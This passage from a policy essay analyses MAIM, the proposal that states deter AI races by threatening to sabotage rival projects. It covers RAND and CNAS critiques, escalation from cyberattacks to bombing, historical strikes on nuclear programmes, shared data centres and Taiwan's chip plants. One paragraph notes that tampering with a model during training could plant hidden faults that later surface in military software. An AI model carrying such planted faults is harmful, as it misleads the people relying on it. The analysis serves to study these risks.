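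MAIM's proponents want a ban on fortification, modelled on the ABM Treaty, to prevent this. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, though they don't firmly recommend it: the United States could harden its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreement on red lines, and it would preserve the chance of an American victory. A rival could then no longer count on stopping the project later, so it would have more reason to act early.

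Hardening a data centre by building it underground takes a long time, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that rivals could sabotage it at any point during construction. Israel similarly struck Iraq's Osirak reactor before it held any fuel, partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material. If a government started digging, its rivals would know years in advance when their best chance to attack would end.

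## Does an attack on an AI project stay limited?

The worked model represented all possible retaliation by the victim as one number, R. The case for sabotage depends on R staying small, so that a government that wrecks a rival's training run can expect sanctions or a cyberattack, but not a war.

### RAND's critique of MAIM

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) answered Hendrycks and colleagues within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, too many for the other to hit without nuclear weapons. They also argue that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then block the attack, so the trailing state has to strike before that point and the leader has to reach it first. Since nobody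 can say exactly when a rival's project becomes dangerous, each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because it requires both sides to be ready to strike first instead of relying on secure retaliation.

Suppose that two rivals can each disable the other's project with certainty. Each side's payoff is 100 if only its own project survives, −100 if only its rival's survives, −20 if neither survives, and 0 if both do. If the victim can't hit back, striking first yields 100 and waiting yields at most 0, so both sides have reason to strike immediately. If the victim can always hit back, striking first yields −20, while waiting yields −20 if the other side strikes and 0 if it doesn't. Waiting is then better for any side that isn't certain of being attacked.

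MAIM comes closer to the second case as long as each side's hackers keep their access to the other's project. But a government can't be sure that its access will still work next month, and it may not find out that it has lost access until it tries to retaliate. This doubt moves the example back toward the first case, where striking early is the better choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja's general answer is that the alternative to managed sabotage is an unmanaged race. This partly answers the objection about timing, because a trailing state would have reason to strike early even if no one had proposed MAIM. But a declared policy of sabotage gives the leading state an additional reason to hurry, which their answer doesn't address.

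The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. Other countries would probably side with the critics, judging by the response to Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. Israel described the raid as self-defence, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously. A government that sabotaged an AI project would be making a similar claim about a danger that is harder to demonstrate than a reactor.

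### The alternative from RAND

Mazarr proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI so that neither feared falling far behind, and make its AI industry and its society hard to disable, partly by dispersing and concealing data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

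These proposals are almost the reverse of MAIM's ban on fortification because they rest on a different forecast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with many advantages taking years to have practical effects. On that view, no single moment offers total dominance, so no government needs to attack to prevent one. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says countries become unpredictable when they act on expectations about AGI, because those expectations leave so much room for misunderstanding.

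If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, his remedy could fail badly. A rival would be unable to stop recursive self-improvement in a hardened and hidden project, and a frightened government would soon break a promise not to attack. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a related weakness in a model of two states that can't directly observe each other's compliance. Verification becomes less effective as the rivals come to believe that AGI is near, because little time remains to punish cheating. The researchers suggest linking what a state gets after AGI to how it behaved beforehand, but someone would have to arrange that well in advance.

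### Stokes on cyberattack and bombing

Jacob Stokes wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to government. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and follows US–China competition through four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. He doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost.

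Stokes nonetheless wants Washington to prepare for losing the race. He recommends using a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. At an online event about the report, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures.

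He ranks those measures by escalation risk. Physical infiltration and cyberattack come first, and TechRadar quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs are the last and most dangerous option. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article on the report, gives his reasons as being that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal behaviour short of war, while bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. The article adds that the report doesn't consider how China would probably respond to bombing, although the value of that option depends on the response.

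Stokes's point that data centres can be bombed with conventional munitions is compatible with Mazarr's view, because conventional bombs could wreck one site but stopping a whole country's AI research would take attacks on hundreds. A strike on one site is more likely to stay limited, but a victim with other sites could carry on working. Strikes on hundreds might stop the work for a long time, but the victim would have every reason to see them as the opening of a war. The main difficulty with physical strikes as a deterrent is that those that do more to stop a rival's work are less likely to stay limited.

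### Chinese reactions

Chinese state media treated Stokes's report as evidence of hostile intent. The Global Times editorial *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* compares armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and notes that both countries are nuclear powers. It warns that the global digital order will collapse once any country can label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports the charge that Stokes uses a technology that doesn't yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, pushing technological competition toward a shooting war.

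Neither charge depends on who builds AGI first, so both would also apply to MAIM. They are public statements, written partly to embarrass Washington, and we can't tell from them what Chinese leaders would do after an attack. But they suggest how Beijing would describe an attack to its own citizens. A government that had called a data centre civilian infrastructure and an attack on it terrorism would find it awkward not to respond.

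The two countries also see the AI race differently. Stokes thinks Beijing is giving AGI higher priority, but that China's AI community is less focused on it than Silicon Valley is. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If these accounts are right, Chinese leaders have less reason to attack an American project than MAIM assumes, and would be more likely to see an American attack as unprovoked.

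### Preventive attacks, made and not made

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI might tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. A later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, describes when an attack is most likely. Leaders have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they expect that the change will be rapid and that the first state to develop and adopt AGI will keep its advantage.

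The newsletter Import AI quotes this finding and takes it to mean that the leading state is the likelier attacker. But the conditions fit a trailing state at least as well, because the trailing state would suffer from a rapid and lasting shift. RAND has since begun running a game called Breakwater to study when competitors would turn to cyberattack or military force and how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes the game.

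All of the conditions are beliefs, so they can change even if the technology doesn't. MAIM's proponents want governments to understand that superintelligence could bring lasting dominance, because a threat to stop it makes no sense otherwise. A government that accepts this has a motive for a preventive attack, whether or not it also adopts the proposed safeguards.

The American debate over China's nuclear programme shows what can hold a government back from attacking a rival's project. According to William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), President Kennedy took the danger very seriously, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would help restrain China or tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance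 of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked strike alone, and China tested one the following month.

Johnson's advisers held back in 1964 partly because they thought they could tolerate the result. In the worked model's terms, they put the stake, L, fairly low. MAIM describes leaders who put it extremely high, so the advisers' restraint is weak evidence that those leaders would also hold back.

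In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Soviet officials passed similar hints to other governments. Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) credits Soviet threats with bringing China into talks about the border. The threats also frightened Chinese leaders into leaving Beijing and putting their forces on high alert that October. This is perhaps the closest precedent for MAIM, because both states already had nuclear weapons and one was threatening the other's weapons programme. The threats did not stop China from building its arsenal, and the two countries came close to war.

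Governments that attacked nuclear programmes have often escaped serious retaliation. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Syria did not retaliate when Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so the Syrian government did not have to respond to a public humiliation. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar, but a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days.

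The first exchange with Iran stayed limited, but that did not keep the second one limited. After the American and Israeli attacks of February 2026, the war spread to countries that had not attacked Iran, including the Emirates and Bahrain, where Amazon's data centres were hit.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, studied attacks that states made or considered on the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. It found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. China meets all three conditions as a potential target of the United States. The one large difference is that China has nuclear weapons and could destroy American cities in return.

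### Do cyberattacks stay below the threshold of war?

The record supports Stokes's belief that states tolerate cyberattacks. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 pairs had used cyberattacks on each other, in about 110 mostly minor incidents. Some attacks accompanied a war, as in Georgia in 2008, but none started one.

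Public opinion may help keep an attack limited. Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider's *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) reports survey experiments in which Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. Governments have also used cyberattacks as a substitute for force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly launched a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead.

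Stuxnet is the closest case to sabotage of an AI project. Iran did not go to war over it. In 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and hackers working for Iranian companies flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. Many analysts read these attacks as retaliation. If they were, Iran responded with cyberattacks of its own but chose different targets, including a company in a third country.

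This record doesn't rule out a high risk of war from repeated attacks. If about 110 incidents led to no wars, the chance that any one incident starts a war could be as high as 2.7 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, assuming the incidents were alike and independent. At that rate, a campaign of 50 attacks would have a 75 per cent chance of starting a war. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, which is also consistent with the record, the campaign's chance would be 5 per cent.

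Most past cyberattacks did little harm. Erica and Shawn Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), argue that cyber operations rarely escalate because they take a long time to prepare and their effects are usually limited and uncertain. To deter a race for superintelligence, a cyberattack would have to work reliably and do decisive damage to something the victim thinks its survival depends on, so it would lack the features that have kept cyber conflict mild.

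In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, participants blamed China for a cyberattack that had killed 26 people and called it an act of war. An attack on a training run need not kill anyone, so the evidence as a whole suggests that quiet tampering would probably stay limited. There is no good precedent for a cyberattack that disables a national project at a critical moment.

### When other people depend on the data centre

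The companies that train AI models also rent out computers, often to customers who have nothing to do with AI. On 20 October 2025, an accidental fault at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia caused more than 6.5 million website outages, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), and disrupted banks, logistics and government. If a saboteur aiming at a training run caused a similar failure, the victim would see an attack on its economy and might not believe that the AI project was the target.

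The Gulf strikes caused this kind of disruption deliberately. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that moderate damage to Amazon's buildings interrupted banking and consumer services, among others. On 11 March, ten days after the first strikes in the Emirates, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Data centres had become targets for both sides, although no AI project was at issue.

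Armed forces and AI developers rent computing power from the same companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which also supply AI developers. According to the Georgia Tech account of the Gulf strikes, attackers will probably keep choosing Amazon's data centres because disrupting them disrupts a country's military and society together. This is a serious problem for a saboteur who wants a limited response, because a country that loses military computing during a crisis could see the loss as preparation for an attack.

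James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) argues that because some satellites, radars and communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear operations, a state that loses them in a conventional attack may conclude that its rival is about to strike its nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that a commercial AI data centre supports nuclear command in the United States or China. But a bombing raid on sites deep inside China would probably involve attacks on air defences too, and Chinese commanders would have to guess the raid's purpose within minutes.

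As armed forces come to rely on AI, the risk extends beyond shared buildings. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study commissioned by the British foreign ministry, examines how attacks on AI in military and critical infrastructure systems could undermine strategic stability, and finds that researchers had largely neglected the subject. A saboteur who tampers with a model during training may not know where the owner will later use it, so a hidden fault that spoils a research assistant could also appear in software that advises a general.

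A cyberattack can do damage well beyond its target. Stuxnet spread to computers in many countries but did damage only where it found the particular equipment used at Natanz. NotPetya was indiscriminate. It interrupted operations at an American hospital group and at the drug maker Merck, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. An attack on an AI project can be as selective as Stuxnet, but that takes time and detailed knowledge of the target, which a government may not have if it is reacting to an AI that suddenly begins improving itself.

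### Remote siting

Building data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would reduce the danger to civilians from missile strikes. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, whose metropolitan area has more than a million people, so a strike there would endanger many more people than a strike on a rural site.

An attack on a data centre also harms people who use its computers from elsewhere. A hospital that keeps its records there loses them, however far away it is. To spare such users, owners would have to keep AI projects on separate sites without outside customers, but the industry is moving towards shared sites. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, notes that many operators are converting conventional data centres to handle a mix of ordinary computing and AI.

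A rival would also have fewer qualms about attacking a separate, remote site. In the worked model, a rival that had unreliable means of sabotage and faced harsh retaliation left the project alone, because it expected to lose 60 by attacking and save only 50. If remote siting cuts the likely death toll and so reduces the retaliation from 120 to 80, the rival expects to lose only 40, so it attacks. The race still goes ahead, because sabotage fails 70 per cent of the time. Remote siting therefore makes each attack less harmful but could make attacks more frequent, and it strengthens deterrence only if sabotage is already reliable.

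### An agreed ladder

The other safeguard, a shared escalation ladder, works only if both sides can agree on one. One test of whether they could is Schelling's argument in *Arms and Influence* that limits in war hold when they are simple and conspicuous, such as a river or a ban on all use of gas. Enemies who can't negotiate may still both refrain from using gas, but if some gas is allowed, each side has to guess how much the other will accept.

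By this standard, the ladder has one clear threshold, between cyberattack and bombing, which Stokes also identifies. The lower steps are much less distinct, since a cyberattack on a cooling system may do as much damage as one on a power plant. So the most likely agreement is a tacit one that allows hacking but not bombing.

Such an agreement would make war less likely, but each side would also know how to make its project safe. A state that secured its networks well enough could race without fear, because its rival would have to break the rule against physical strikes to stop it. If the rival said it might still bomb, the rule would lose much of its value. MAIM depends on a believable threat of physical strikes in case cyberattacks fail, but also on both sides' confidence that a cyberattack won't lead to physical strikes.

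MIRI calls the deterrence calculus volatile because the stakes are immense and uncertain. Gradual escalation gives a rival time to reconsider between steps, but a government that feared losing within weeks to a recursively self-improving AI would have reason to skip the milder steps.

### Taiwan's chip plants

The two countries would also rank the same act differently, especially an act against Taiwan. China can't buy the best American chips, and an attack on the Taiwanese plants that make them would hurt every large American AI project at once. In *AI 2027* and the other stories, Chinese leaders consider this option. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and might call a blockade an internal matter, while Washington, which arms Taiwan, would see it as an attack on a partner. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) notes growing concern in the United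 States that China may try to annex the island by force. An agreed escalation ladder for AI would have to settle where acts against Taiwan rank, which the two governments have failed to do in every other context.

Cutting off new chips works slowly, so a state relying on it to win would have to act long before a recursion began, when it was least sure that one would happen. The damage would also reach far beyond AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of annual global output. Factories in China also depend on Taiwanese chips.

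In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that the United States and Taiwan plan to destroy TSMC's chip factories if China invaded, so that China would gain nothing by seizing them. When the US congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that his armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the factories. A dispute between the United States and China over a training run could therefore involve Taiwan if either side targeted the factories, since Taiwan need not consent to an attack and has its own army guarding them.
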